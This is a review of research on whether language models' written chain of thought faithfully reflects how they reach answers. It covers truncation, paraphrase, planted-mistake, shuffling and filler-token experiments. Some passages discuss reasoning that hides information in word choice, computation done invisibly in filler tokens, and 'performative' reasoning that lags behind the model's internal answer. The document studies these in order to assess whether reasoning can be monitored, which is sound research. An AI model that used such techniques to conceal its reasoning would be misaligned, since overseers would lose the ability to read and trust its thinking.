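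Low scores make it harder to detect any effect of notation. On ten of the 40 kinds of problem, every score was zero, even when the computer ran the code. Models did better on three simple kinds, but scores with and without code were still close, at 47.3% with code and 46.2% in ordinary language. The models also explained in words what their code did before they answered, so code did not completely replace ordinary reasoning.

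Tong and colleagues left out responses that they couldn't read. With those excluded, Claude Opus 4.6 looks like an exception, scoring 52.7% in ordinary language and 73.4% when it worked through code, but the code score covers only 158 of the 350 problems. If all the missing responses counted as wrong, the scores would be 49.7% for ordinary language and 33.1% for code.

In another experiment, Tong and colleagues had models turn their code back into ordinary language. They then gave a model the question alone, with the original reasoning in words, or with the translated code. On one set of problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 32.7% with the question alone, 55.7% with the original reasoning and 50.0% with a translation made with five examples to follow. That translation provided about 75% of the benefit of the original reasoning. Translations made without examples provided only 42%, so a poor translation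 can make the code appear to have left something out.

### Familiarity, spare capacity and need

Models did about equally well in code and in ordinary language, both of which are very common in their training text. They did much worse in languages such as Yoruba, which can express the same steps but make up far less of that text. Familiarity therefore affects accuracy even when a style can express every step. It can also explain why the same instruction lowers one model's accuracy but not another's, since models differ in what they have learned to write.

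How well a model handles an imposed style also seems to depend on its spare capacity. *StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organizing reasoning in 15 open models. Styles that have a model search through several possible solutions helped on open-ended puzzles but failed in smaller models, which tended to guess early and to be poor at following instructions about their reasoning. On more structured tasks, short styles used much less text without losing accuracy, so a model's usual chain of thought can contain a lot that isn't needed.

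Fan points out that Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally accurate on hard maths when they reasoned freely, but detailed JSON harmed only Haiku. On the 77 problems that both solved, Sonnet typically used 94 tokens and Haiku 665, which Fan takes as a sign that Sonnet had more capacity to spare. But a model that can solve a problem in 94 tokens also needs less written reasoning, so JSON had fewer steps to disrupt. Haiku would lose more under either explanation, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

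Letting models reason freely before they wrote any JSON recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. This shows that the models could produce both the solution and the format, but not at the same time. They may have lacked the capacity to do both at once, or they may have needed ordinary written steps, which they could now write first. GPT-4o's fall to 17% when it could give only an answer is better evidence that models need those steps, because that format removed the reasoning and demanded little else.

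## Cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer

Fan's answer-only format stopped GPT-4o from writing any reasoning. In early answering, also called truncation, the model first writes its full chain of thought. Researchers then delete everything after a chosen point and ask the model for its answer. If this answer matches the one the model gave after its full reasoning, the model could reach it without the deleted text.

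A different test makes the same cut but lets the model carry on reasoning. Suppose a model multiplying 47 by 86 has written only that 47 × 80 = 3,760. If it has to answer immediately, it must work out 47 × 6 and add the two products without writing anything. If it can carry on, it will probably write 47 × 6 = 282 and finish as before. Its answer then shows where the partial reasoning tends to lead, but not whether the model could already have answered correctly at the cut.

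### The 2023 experiment

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues studied an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. It had no special training to reason at length, so they began its reply with "Let's think step by step". They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, with chains averaging only four sentences. After each chain, they asked for the single most likely answer.

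They then cut each chain after every sentence, starting with no text, and asked for the answer in the same way. At each cut, they recorded how often the model's answer matched its answer after the full chain. These percentages form a curve that ends at 100%. To summarize the curve in one number, they measured the area between it and the 100% line. The area is 0 if the answer never changes and close to 1 if the model reaches its final answer only at the end. In the same paper, they also reworded the reasoning, planted mistakes in it and replaced it with dots.

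| Questions | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% on ARC Easy and two other sets of science questions. The area was only weakly related to how much reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have corrected only slightly more answers than it made wrong. Early answering can therefore detect an effect of the text even when the gap between the baselines is too small a divisor for retained gain to be useful.

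Lanham and colleagues also compared how often reasoning changed the answers of models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, it changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning, and models of every size were more likely to do so when the sums were easier. The researchers suspected that models with fewer than 13 billion parameters couldn't make good use of reasoning. These results are now mainly of historical interest because current reasoning models write thousands of words, while the 175-billion-parameter model wrote four sentences.

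### A flat curve and a late rise

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave a model longer and longer pieces of correct solutions to school maths problems and asked for the answer after each step. The table compares the model's accuracy with an invented flat curve.

| Steps shown | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat curve (invented) | 96% | 96% | 97% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
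| Late rise (Garcia) | 2% | 5% | 27% | 53% | 77% | 99% |

If the cuts are evenly spaced, the area above the flat curve is about 0.03, and the area above Garcia's is about 0.58. The flat curve would show that the model rarely needs written steps on these problems, though it might still use the ones it sees.

The late rise shows that the model needed something in the text, so the steps can't merely have justified an answer it could already give. The text could still omit part of what produced the answer, as the reasoning about thyroid patients did.

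Garcia's curve shows how a model uses a correct solution that someone else supplies. When Qwen 2.5-3B wrote its own reasoning on similar problems, its accuracy also rose late, from 1.5% with no steps to 27% after three steps and 56% at the end of its reasoning.

Many curves rise early and then flatten. If a model already gives its final answer after two of ten steps, it didn't need the last eight, but the first two may have been essential. Only getting the same answer with no written reasoning shows that the model could do without it.

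### Early answers in reasoning models

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, applied the test to five open reasoning models. They cut each chain of thought at every tenth of its length and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full chain, and it rose fastest after the first 60% of the chain.

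Accuracy might have risen because the prompt got longer, or because any text in the style of reasoning improves answers. Ballon and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning with other text of the same length. Across the models and two sets of questions, the full original reasoning raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points. Random tokens changed it by between −4 and +4 points, and the original tokens in a random order raised it by between 0 and 11. Reasoning about a different question had the usual style and structure, but changed accuracy by between −18 and +3 points. That text may have misled the models. But since random tokens didn't help much either, most of the gain seems to have come from the reasoning's content about the question.

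Ballon and colleagues also took reasoning chains that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave part of each chain to another, usually stronger, model. Given the first fifth of a chain on GPQA Diamond, the second model was right 21% to 34% of the time if it had to answer immediately, and 43% to 68% if it could continue reasoning. So a model that would answer wrongly at the cut can often still reach the right answer if it continues.

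The kind of answer required also affects the curve. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, asked open reasoning models for an answer after every sentence. On multiple-choice questions, the answer never changed in 50% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. On maths problems with numerical answers, the range was only 8% to 31%. Some of this difference probably comes from the subject matter, but a model is also more likely to repeat an answer by chance when there are only four options. They also report that one model's answers changed in only 32% of cases, but that average includes choosing a software tool, a task on which its answer almost never changed.

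They also found that answers often changed for a sentence or two and then changed back. On the numerical problems, this typically happened several times in a chain of thought. A single cut can fall during one of these brief changes, so it is better to cut in many places.

In longer chains of thought, much of the text comes after the model could have given its final answer. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B answer after every 2,048 tokens of reasoning. On a set of hard problems, the model wrote about 7,400 tokens on average before its answers settled on the final one, and about 8,700 afterwards. The first answer came after 2,048 tokens, so these figures don't measure how often the model could have answered without any reasoning.

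### Comparing early answers with what the text discloses

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used three methods to predict the final answers of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, from partial chains of thought. They made the model answer early, trained a *probe* (a small classifier) to predict the answer from the model's internal activity, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the partial text and report which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached. They call reasoning *performative* if a probe or an early answer reveals the final answer well before the text does.

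On exam questions that mostly test knowledge, the probes and early answers were accurate from the start, while the reader took much longer to identify the answer. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning, where 0 means the rates were the same. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.42 on the exam questions and 0.01 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.44 and 0.23, so the mismatch was smaller on the harder questions but still present.

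In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order" from four options. The probe gave one option over 90% probability before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another example, about Python, the probe at first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the model noted that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to a different answer.

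These comparisons show when the text reveals an answer, not whether the answer depends on the text. The researchers told the reader to give no answer if the text hadn't indicated one, so a chain of thought that works through a problem and states its conclusion at the end would seem to lag behind the probe, even if the model was using every step.

Stopping the model early gives better evidence that it didn't need the later text. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, describes such a test in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*. The researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer. This cut token use by 68% on the exam questions and 33% on GPQA Diamond, with almost no loss of accuracy.

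### Why an early answer can mislead

Text written after the model can already give its final answer may be checking that answer. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, so early answering makes the check look unnecessary. Lorup could identify the point where the answer settled only by looking back from the end. When he instead stopped Qwen3.5-9B as soon as three early answers in a row agreed, its accuracy on the hard problems fell by 9.2 points. The model would have gone on to revise many of those answers.

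Lorup also trained a version of the model on its own shortest correct solutions. This version used about a third fewer tokens, mostly by dropping the kind of reasoning that comes after the answer has settled. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, it was as accurate as the original. When both models could write up to 80,000, it solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems, with a margin of error from 1 to 49. *TERMINATOR* (2026), a study of when to stop a model's reasoning, also notes that harder problems may require more reasoning after an answer first appears, so that the model can correct itself.

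Later text can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied models that predict events. On 67% of questions, the answer a model gave immediately matched the one it usually gave after reasoning. But on two-thirds of questions, reasoning raised the probability the model put on its leading answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) warns against concluding that the text a model writes after settling on an early answer is useless to it.

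Forcing an answer also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, because it was trained to answer after it had finished reasoning. According to *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026), the words that force an answer can push a model away from its learned behaviour, so it may fail to give an answer it would have reached if left to continue. Lorup likewise found that Qwen3.5-9B did better when it ended its reasoning naturally than when he forced it to answer at the same length. Both effects make the answer seem to arrive later than it did.

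The opposite error can occur when a model keeps reasoning after the cut, because its answer then doesn't show what it could have said at the cut. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes models that carried on reasoning inside their answers in this way. Ballon and colleagues avoided this by allowing only one token for the answer, but formatting then affected which answer the model chose. In 27% of its chains of thought, Qwen3-8B used a maths command that draws a box around an answer. This made it more likely to choose option A, and its accuracy fell when the last tenth of the reasoning was included. If the researchers hadn't cut the reasoning at several points, they might have mistaken this drop for a failure of reasoning.

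### When the answer is already in the text

If the reasoning is cut late, the remaining text may already state the answer. Many solutions to school maths problems end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and a model can copy that number without using the working above it. In Garcia's experiments, damaging the last third of a solution lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. After Garcia removed the closing answer line, the same kind of damage lowered it by only 4 points.

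Garcia also gave models correct working with a wrong answer at the end. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, the 7B version every time, and the 32B version only 1% of the time. The 32B result suggests that larger models are less likely to copy the wrong answer, but Qwen3-14B, a newer model, still did so 48% of the time.

The small models could use the working. In a related test, Qwen 2.5-3B solved 58% of the problems when the solution had no answer line, compared with 6% when it saw only the question. The 7-billion-parameter model followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when that answer came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it came before the question.

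In an early-answering test, copying can distort the end of the curve. If the cut comes just after the model has stated its answer, the model will probably repeat it, whether or not it used the earlier steps. If the answer first appears in the last line, accuracy may jump there because the model can copy the answer rather than because the last step completed the calculation. This might explain part of the rise from 77% to 99% in Garcia's curve, since the full solution normally includes the line that states the answer.

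If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is cut early, it is less likely to be copying an answer it has already stated. Lorup searched the chains of thought for explicit answers and found that only 5% to 11% of the text came after the model had stated its final answer and kept to it. Yet more than half of Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning came after it could give that answer on request. Some of the earlier text may have contained the right number without calling it the answer, so researchers should also look for unlabelled results.

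They could stop the curve before the answer first appears, or delete the answer everywhere it appears. Replacing it with other words can cause new problems. When Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, Phi-3-mini, another small model, reversed the sign of 58 of its 100 answers.

### Cutting compared with imposing a style

Truncation removes part of the reasoning after the model has written it in its usual style, whereas an imposed style changes the reasoning as the model writes it. Truncation therefore avoids any loss of accuracy from an unfamiliar style, and there is no need to check whether the model followed a style instruction. Plotting accuracy against the amount of reasoning kept also shows both baselines, no reasoning and free reasoning.

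But a cut removes steps without letting the model write them another way. A model that multiplies 47 by 86 in rhyme can still write both partial products, 3,760 and 282. If a researcher cuts its ordinary working after 3,760, the model loses the 282 and any benefit from the extra tokens. Early answering can therefore show that a model needed something in the later text, but not whether it needed its usual wording or notation. Imposing a style is a better way to test that.

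Researchers could combine the tests by having the model reason in an imposed style and then cutting that reasoning short. Suppose a model gets 40% of problems right with no reasoning and 75% with rhymed reasoning. If its accuracy climbs steadily as it sees more of the verse, and verse about other problems doesn't help, the model is probably using the mathematical content. If it already scores 75% after the first line, the rest of the verse adds little to its accuracy.

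In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) combined an imposed format with limits on length. They told four models to reason in code, in prose comments, in both, in their usual way, or not at all, and limited each response to between 10% and 70% of the tokens it would normally use in that format. With the 50% limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 53% of the problems when it answered directly, but only 17% when it reasoned in its usual way. With the 30% limit, Gemini 3 Flash solved 43% when it reasoned in code and none when it reasoned in prose.

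Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads models and that unfinished code preserves more of its meaning than unfinished prose. However, they limited how many tokens the models could write and do not describe asking separately for an answer when the tokens ran out. A model that ran out before reaching an answer would be marked wrong, even if it could have answered correctly when asked. This likely explains a score of 0%, and it resembles what happened to Claude Haiku's long JSON responses.

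Another weakness of the comparison between code and prose is that a computer ran the code. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, having a computer run the code accounted for nearly all the benefit of using code. Code and prose also had different token limits, because the limits depended on how much each model normally wrote in each format. A fairer test would give both formats the same limit, have the model work out the code's result itself, and ask for an answer whenever the model reached the limit.

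## Rewording, reordering or corrupting the reasoning

Early answering removes part of a chain of thought and leaves the rest as the model wrote it. Researchers can also keep the reasoning but reword it, shuffle it or add a mistake to it. If the answer changes, the model was probably using whatever they altered, but an unchanged answer is much harder to interpret.

### What rewording can rule out

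A paraphrase test checks whether an answer depends on the exact wording of the reasoning or only on its meaning. Suppose a model working out 47 × 86 has written that 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282. A second model changes this to "multiplying 47 by 80 gives 3,760, and multiplying it by 6 gives 282". The first model reads the new version and still answers 4,042. It may have added the two figures, which the rewording preserved, or it may have ignored the text, in which case no rewording could have changed its answer. The unchanged answer therefore doesn't show whether the model used the written reasoning.

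Rewording the reasoning is a better test for ruling out a hidden code. A model could in principle store information in its choice of words or punctuation, for example by using bulleted lists to mean one thing and numbered lists another. Its answer would then depend on the written reasoning, but a reader couldn't tell what the model was using it for. Rewording should disrupt the code and lower accuracy, unless the changes are too small or too regular to do so.

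In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the beginning of each chain of thought. They didn't have the end reworded because it almost always stated the answer, which the original model could have copied. The rewording model wasn't shown the question, so nothing prompted it to steer the text towards the right answer. The original model then continued from the reworded beginning and answered. Accuracy stayed close to its original level on almost all of the eight sets of questions.

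How much this shows depends on the questions. Reasoning had clearly improved accuracy on the algebra problems, so they could be used to test whether that gain survives rewording. It had made no difference on the easy science questions, so accuracy there would probably have stayed the same even if the model had ignored both the original and the reworded reasoning.

In 2025, researchers looked for a hidden code in the written reasoning of an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They took 10,000 of its correct chains of thought on maths problems and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them. They then trained one copy of the underlying base model, which had not yet learned to reason at length, to write like the reworded versions, and another to write like the originals. The two copies were almost equally accurate on a set of competition problems. If the original reasoning had relied on a code that rewording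 destroys, the copy trained on the reworded versions should have done worse.

This experiment also gave evidence that the reasoning mattered, since the base model did poorly after training on empty chains of thought. The researchers trained the model rather than just swapping in reworded text because the swap seemed to distract it, which could lower accuracy even if the original text contained no hidden code. They tested only one early version of one model on maths, so their result can't rule out hidden codes that appear later in training or on other tasks.

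### When rewording removes the doubts

Some reasoning models lose accuracy when another model rewords their reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, collected chains of thought from nine open models on 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They stopped each chain at one of five points, altered it in one of seven ways, and had the same model continue it eight times. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

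Models recovered in most cases, but rewording caused the most consistent drop. It also made the text sound more certain. About 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", compared with about 7% in the reworded text and about 8% in what the models wrote next. Seven of the nine models also wrote 22% to 62% less overall, while the other two wrote far more.

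Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the models lost accuracy because they checked themselves less. Adding "Wait" after an early rewording raised the recovery rate on logic problems by 3 percentage points, which fits this explanation. But "Wait" also helped after other kinds of change, so it may simply help in general.

The researchers checked 100 of the reworded chains by hand and found that they kept the original meaning. But a phrase like "wait, is that right?" can prompt a model to redo a calculation, so removing it takes away part of the method even if every fact remains. The reworded reasoning in the Claude experiment often kept such phrases, including "This is wrong. Let's try something different," which may be one reason its accuracy held up.

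### Planting a mistake

A corruption test changes the meaning of the reasoning. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed the 24% to 20%. The model continued from the altered sentence and used the new figure to get 6%, which wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

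Lanham and colleagues scored how often answers changed with the same measure they used for early answering, where 0 means that the answer never changed. The algebra problems scored 0.52 and the easy science questions 0.07. Every set scored somewhat higher than it did for early answering, perhaps because a mistake can mislead the model as well as remove a correct step. The scores may still be too low, because up to a fifth of the planted sentences may not have contained a plausible mistake.

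Jia and Mu used a similar design to study how this dependence changes with difficulty. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and let the model continue. This table shows each model's normal accuracy, followed by how often it reached a wrong answer after the planted mistake:

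| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5%, then 3.9% wrong | 55.3%, then 12.4% wrong | 38.5%, then 5.1% wrong |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8%, then 22.3% wrong | 40.8%, then 62.8% wrong | 52.4%, then 2.7% wrong |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 57.9%, then 40.9% wrong | 40.1%, then 65.5% wrong | 20.2%, then 16.8% wrong |

Each model went wrong more often on the questions it found harder. DeepSeek's results fit this pattern too, because it was more accurate on exam questions than on school maths and also went wrong less often on them. Jia and Mu treat it as a partial exception because it went wrong less often on the exam questions. DeepSeek also went wrong less often overall than the other models. It learned from the output of a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and Jia and Mu suggest this made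 it better at checking itself.

The effect of a mistake depended on more than its kind. Changing a number or an arithmetic operation led Gemma to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school maths and 64.5% of the time on long arithmetic expressions. Mistakes planted earlier also led to more wrong answers, with an average of 33.5% for the earliest and 22.5% for the latest. Before a later mistake, the model had already written more correct steps that it could rely on.

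### Ignoring a mistake or repairing it

The main objection to corruption tests is that a model can notice a mistake and repair it. Suppose a girl has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The researchers change the reasoning to say that she buys 7, making 12. One model continues, "Wait, the problem says 3, not 7", and answers 8. Another writes only that she has 8 apples. Both give the right answer, but the first must have read the altered step, while the second may have ignored it or may have noticed the conflict and corrected the number without comment.

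Models also correct their own mistakes without saying so. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, to find the perimeter. Following the written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so some of the computation must have happened outside the text. But Barez and colleagues point out that the answer may still depend on the faulty step. Writing that step could have established that the model needed the length of the longest side, even though the number was wrong.

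Whether a model counts as having ignored a mistake or repaired it can depend almost entirely on the definition. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the continuations that hadn't gone wrong, using four versions of the instructions. The share classified as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who sorted 500 continuations agreed 97% of the time, mostly because they counted a repair only if the model visibly engaged with the mistake. Their labels are consistent, but they can't be used to tell whether a model repaired a mistake silently.

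A model's internal activity can contain information about mistakes that its text doesn't show. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares classifiers that detect errors from either the text or the internal activity. Those using internal activity scored 0.20 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, this signal couldn't be used to improve the reasoning in the study, so its presence doesn't show that the model is correcting itself.

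Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer depends more on its written reasoning as problems get harder for the model. Differences in repair could also explain their result. A model that struggles with a problem is less able to spot a false step, so even if it relied on its text equally on easy and hard problems, it would repair more mistakes on the easy ones and go wrong less often. Their result probably reflects both greater reliance on the text and weaker repair on harder problems.

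In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, the models often visibly repaired the damage. After the researchers inserted a Wikipedia passage about slavery into a maths solution, one model wrote that the passage was about the Civil War and returned to its two-digit number. Expressions of doubt became more common immediately after most changes and fell back to normal within about five sentences. Recovering from the Wikipedia passages made the reasoning between 53% and 665% longer, depending on the model, which would not have been necessary if the models had ignored the passages.

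The choice of problems made recovery more likely. The researchers used only problems that all nine models had solved, so that errors would come from the changes and not from a lack of ability. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) treats this kind of filtering as a source of bias. A model can answer correctly by using its written reasoning or by taking a shortcut that bypasses it. Keeping only the questions it got right can therefore leave too many where it has a shortcut, which makes the reasoning look less important than it is across all questions.

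Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to avoid penalizing models for correcting errors. They inserted false steps into reasoning about multiple-choice questions, for example by swapping the letters of the options. A model passed if it explicitly corrected the false step and kept its conclusion, or if it followed the step and changed its conclusion to match. Six open models passed between 46% and 58% of the time on GPQA, averaged over the kinds of false step. A model that corrected the step without saying so would fail, so these rates may understate how often models used the written reasoning.

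The phrasing of the false step also affected the pass rate. QwQ-32B passed 40% of the time when swapped letters appeared as a normal continuation of the reasoning, and 69% when they appeared as a second thought. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a second thought renews the model's attention.

They also replaced the conclusion of the reasoning with a different one, and QwQ-32B's final answer matched it in only about 20% of cases on GPQA. They count a mismatch as unfaithful, but a model that bases its answer on several correct steps rather than a false last line is still using its reasoning. Garcia's small models, which copied a wrong final line after correct working, would score as more faithful on this measure even though they use the steps less.

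Testing a model without written reasoning helps to interpret its recovery from a planted mistake. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) removed the reasoning from 300 solutions to AIME problems. DeepSeek-V3.1 got none of them right when it had to answer immediately, but 46% when it could write first. If a model can't solve a problem without writing but recovers from a planted mistake, its new writing probably produced the answer. The recovery is then evidence that the model didn't need the damaged step, but doesn't show that written reasoning was unnecessary.

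A wrong answer is stronger evidence, especially if it follows from the mistake, such as 4,052 after 282 becomes 292. An unrelated wrong answer could mean that the change only confused the model. When Jia and Mu's human annotators checked 35 apparent failures on the hard reasoning questions, they judged that the model had ignored the mistake in 40% of them, which the marking program had scored incorrectly.

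### Shuffling the words and removing the prose

Models can use reasoning that a person would find almost unreadable. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had one model write a chain of thought and another answer from it. They shuffled the sentences, all the words, or groups of three words that kept their internal order. These are the results for one pair of models:

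| Reasoning given to the model | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | Competition maths (MATH-Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Groups of three words shuffled | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Original order | 84.2% | 72.3% |

Shuffling the sentences hardly mattered. With all the words shuffled, the model kept 57% of the gain from reasoning on the exam questions and 41% on the maths problems. Shuffling groups of three words, with each group kept intact, raised these shares to 83% and 75%. Wang and Wei conclude that most of the benefit of reading finished reasoning comes from its words and short phrases, not from the overall order of the argument.

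They also tested whether stated answers or relevant vocabulary could explain the benefit. Removing sentences that stated the answer made little or no difference on multiple-choice questions. Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of similar length gave almost no benefit, so the model needed more than relevant vocabulary. But shuffled words can still contain the results of earlier work. For example, a model can find 47 × 86 by adding 3,760 and 282, whichever order they appear in.

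Chen, Liao and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer reasoning. They altered chains of thought written by three open models and made each model answer immediately from its own altered text. They report that shuffling the lines lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which holds for AIME, but on programming problems accuracy fell by between 2 and 10 points. Word order matters more in a program than in a list of calculated values, and shuffling all the words lowered OLMo-3.1-32B's accuracy on the programming problems from 56% to almost zero.

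GPT-OSS-120B also did nearly as well on AIME without the words in its reasoning. Its accuracy was 91.3% with the original reasoning and 90.0% after the researchers deleted every letter, leaving only numbers and symbols. This was partly because the remaining text still contained the answer. In one printed example, the reasoning states the correct answer, 70, at least six times. When the researchers deleted both the letters and the correct answer, accuracy fell to 58.7%, and shuffling the remaining lines lowered it to 46.7%. This was still far above the 4.0% that the model scored without reasoning, so the intermediate numbers also helped.

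The researchers inserted the line "Thus answer: 123" up to three times as often as the true answer appeared, and accuracy didn't change, so the model wasn't simply choosing the most common number. Hiding all the digits reduced accuracy to zero, but this result is less informative because every AIME answer is a number, so hiding the digits also hid the answer.

### Reading a solution and finding one

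Wang and Wei explicitly note that shuffling finished reasoning tests how a model reads a solution, not how it finds one. Chen, Liao and colleagues suggest that models might eventually write their steps in parallel, since they can read them in any order, but leave this as an open question. One obstacle is that some steps need the results of others. The line 3,760 + 282 = 4,042 can come first in a shuffled solution only because the model had already worked out both products when it solved the problem.

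A paraphrase has the same limitation. Rewording happens after the model has chosen a method, abandoned its false starts and calculated the intermediate results, and it preserves what that work produced. An unsuitable-style test makes the model do this work while writing in the imposed style. A small model might therefore understand a good solution translated into Yoruba but fail to find that solution when reasoning in Yoruba.

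In the Claude experiment, the trained model had to solve new problems in the reworded style, which an ordinary paraphrase test doesn't require. It did about as well as the copy trained on the original style. But the researchers had asked for ordinary English and common mathematical notation so that the text wouldn't be hard to learn. The result therefore shows only that one suitable style can replace another, and a model might still fail if it had to reason in rhyme or emojis.

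Researchers could directly measure the difference between reading a solution in an unsuitable style and finding one in that style. In the earlier invented example, a model scores 40% with no reasoning, 90% with free reasoning and 75% when it reasons in rhyme. A second model could rewrite the free reasoning in rhyme without seeing the question, and the researchers could remove the final answer so that the first model can't copy it. If the first model then scores 88% with the rhymed version, rhyme can hold nearly all the useful content, and most of the 15-point loss came from having to find the solution in rhyme. If it scores 76%, the more likely problem is that rewriting the reasoning in rhyme loses content. Removing the answer could itself lower the score, so the researchers should also test the original reasoning with its answer removed.

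## Replacing the reasoning with filler, or removing it

Shuffled reasoning still contains intermediate results, such as 3,760 and 282, while filler tokens contain none. If a model answers better after a row of dots than it does immediately, the improvement can't come from what the dots mean. Removing the reasoning also removes the extra tokens, so it measures what the model can do from the question alone.

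### How meaningless tokens could help

A model runs a dot through the same layers as any other token, and those layers can use the dot's position to work on the question. To work out 47 × 86, for example, they could calculate 47 × 80 at one dot and 47 × 6 at another. Higher layers could then add the two results at the answer's position. The partial results, 3,760 and 282, would exist only inside the model, where a reader wouldn't see them.

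Filler tokens let a model do more calculations side by side, but not longer ones. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each step of a calculation takes ten of them. Later positions can use a result from layer 10 only from layer 11 onwards, so the model can do at most six steps in a row before it runs out of layers. With a thousand dots it could do far more six-step calculations, but still no seven-step ones. If it writes down the result of the sixth step, it can read that result at the first layer and do six more steps.

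A model also has to learn to use the spare positions, and early models mostly hadn't. When Lanham and colleagues replaced their model's reasoning with dots in 2023, its accuracy didn't improve. Kshitij Sachan reported similar results for other models that year in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*.

Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that, with special training, small models can learn to use dots in place of written reasoning. One task was to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, which suits dots because different positions can check different combinations at the same time. Models trained with dots could handle longer lists than models trained to answer immediately. But they learned to do this only if their training also included worked examples whose steps didn't depend on one another.

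### Filler and repeated problems in recent models

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that many newer models benefit from filler without special training. The main test used 907 mostly easy competition maths problems. Each prompt included ten example problems with answers but no working, and told the model to reply immediately with just a number. For Claude models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:", so the model could not write any working first.

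The filler, usually the numbers from 1 to 300, came after the problem in the prompt, so the model read it but didn't write it. A model that writes its own emojis might choose them to store information, but it can't do that with a list someone else wrote. In another condition, Greenblatt showed the problem five times instead of adding filler.

| Model | Problem once | With filler | Problem five times |
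|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9.7% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |

An improvement as large as Opus 4.5's would occur by chance less than once in a million times. The changes for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.1, a much newer model than GPT-4o, also got no benefit, so a model's age doesn't reliably predict whether filler will help it.

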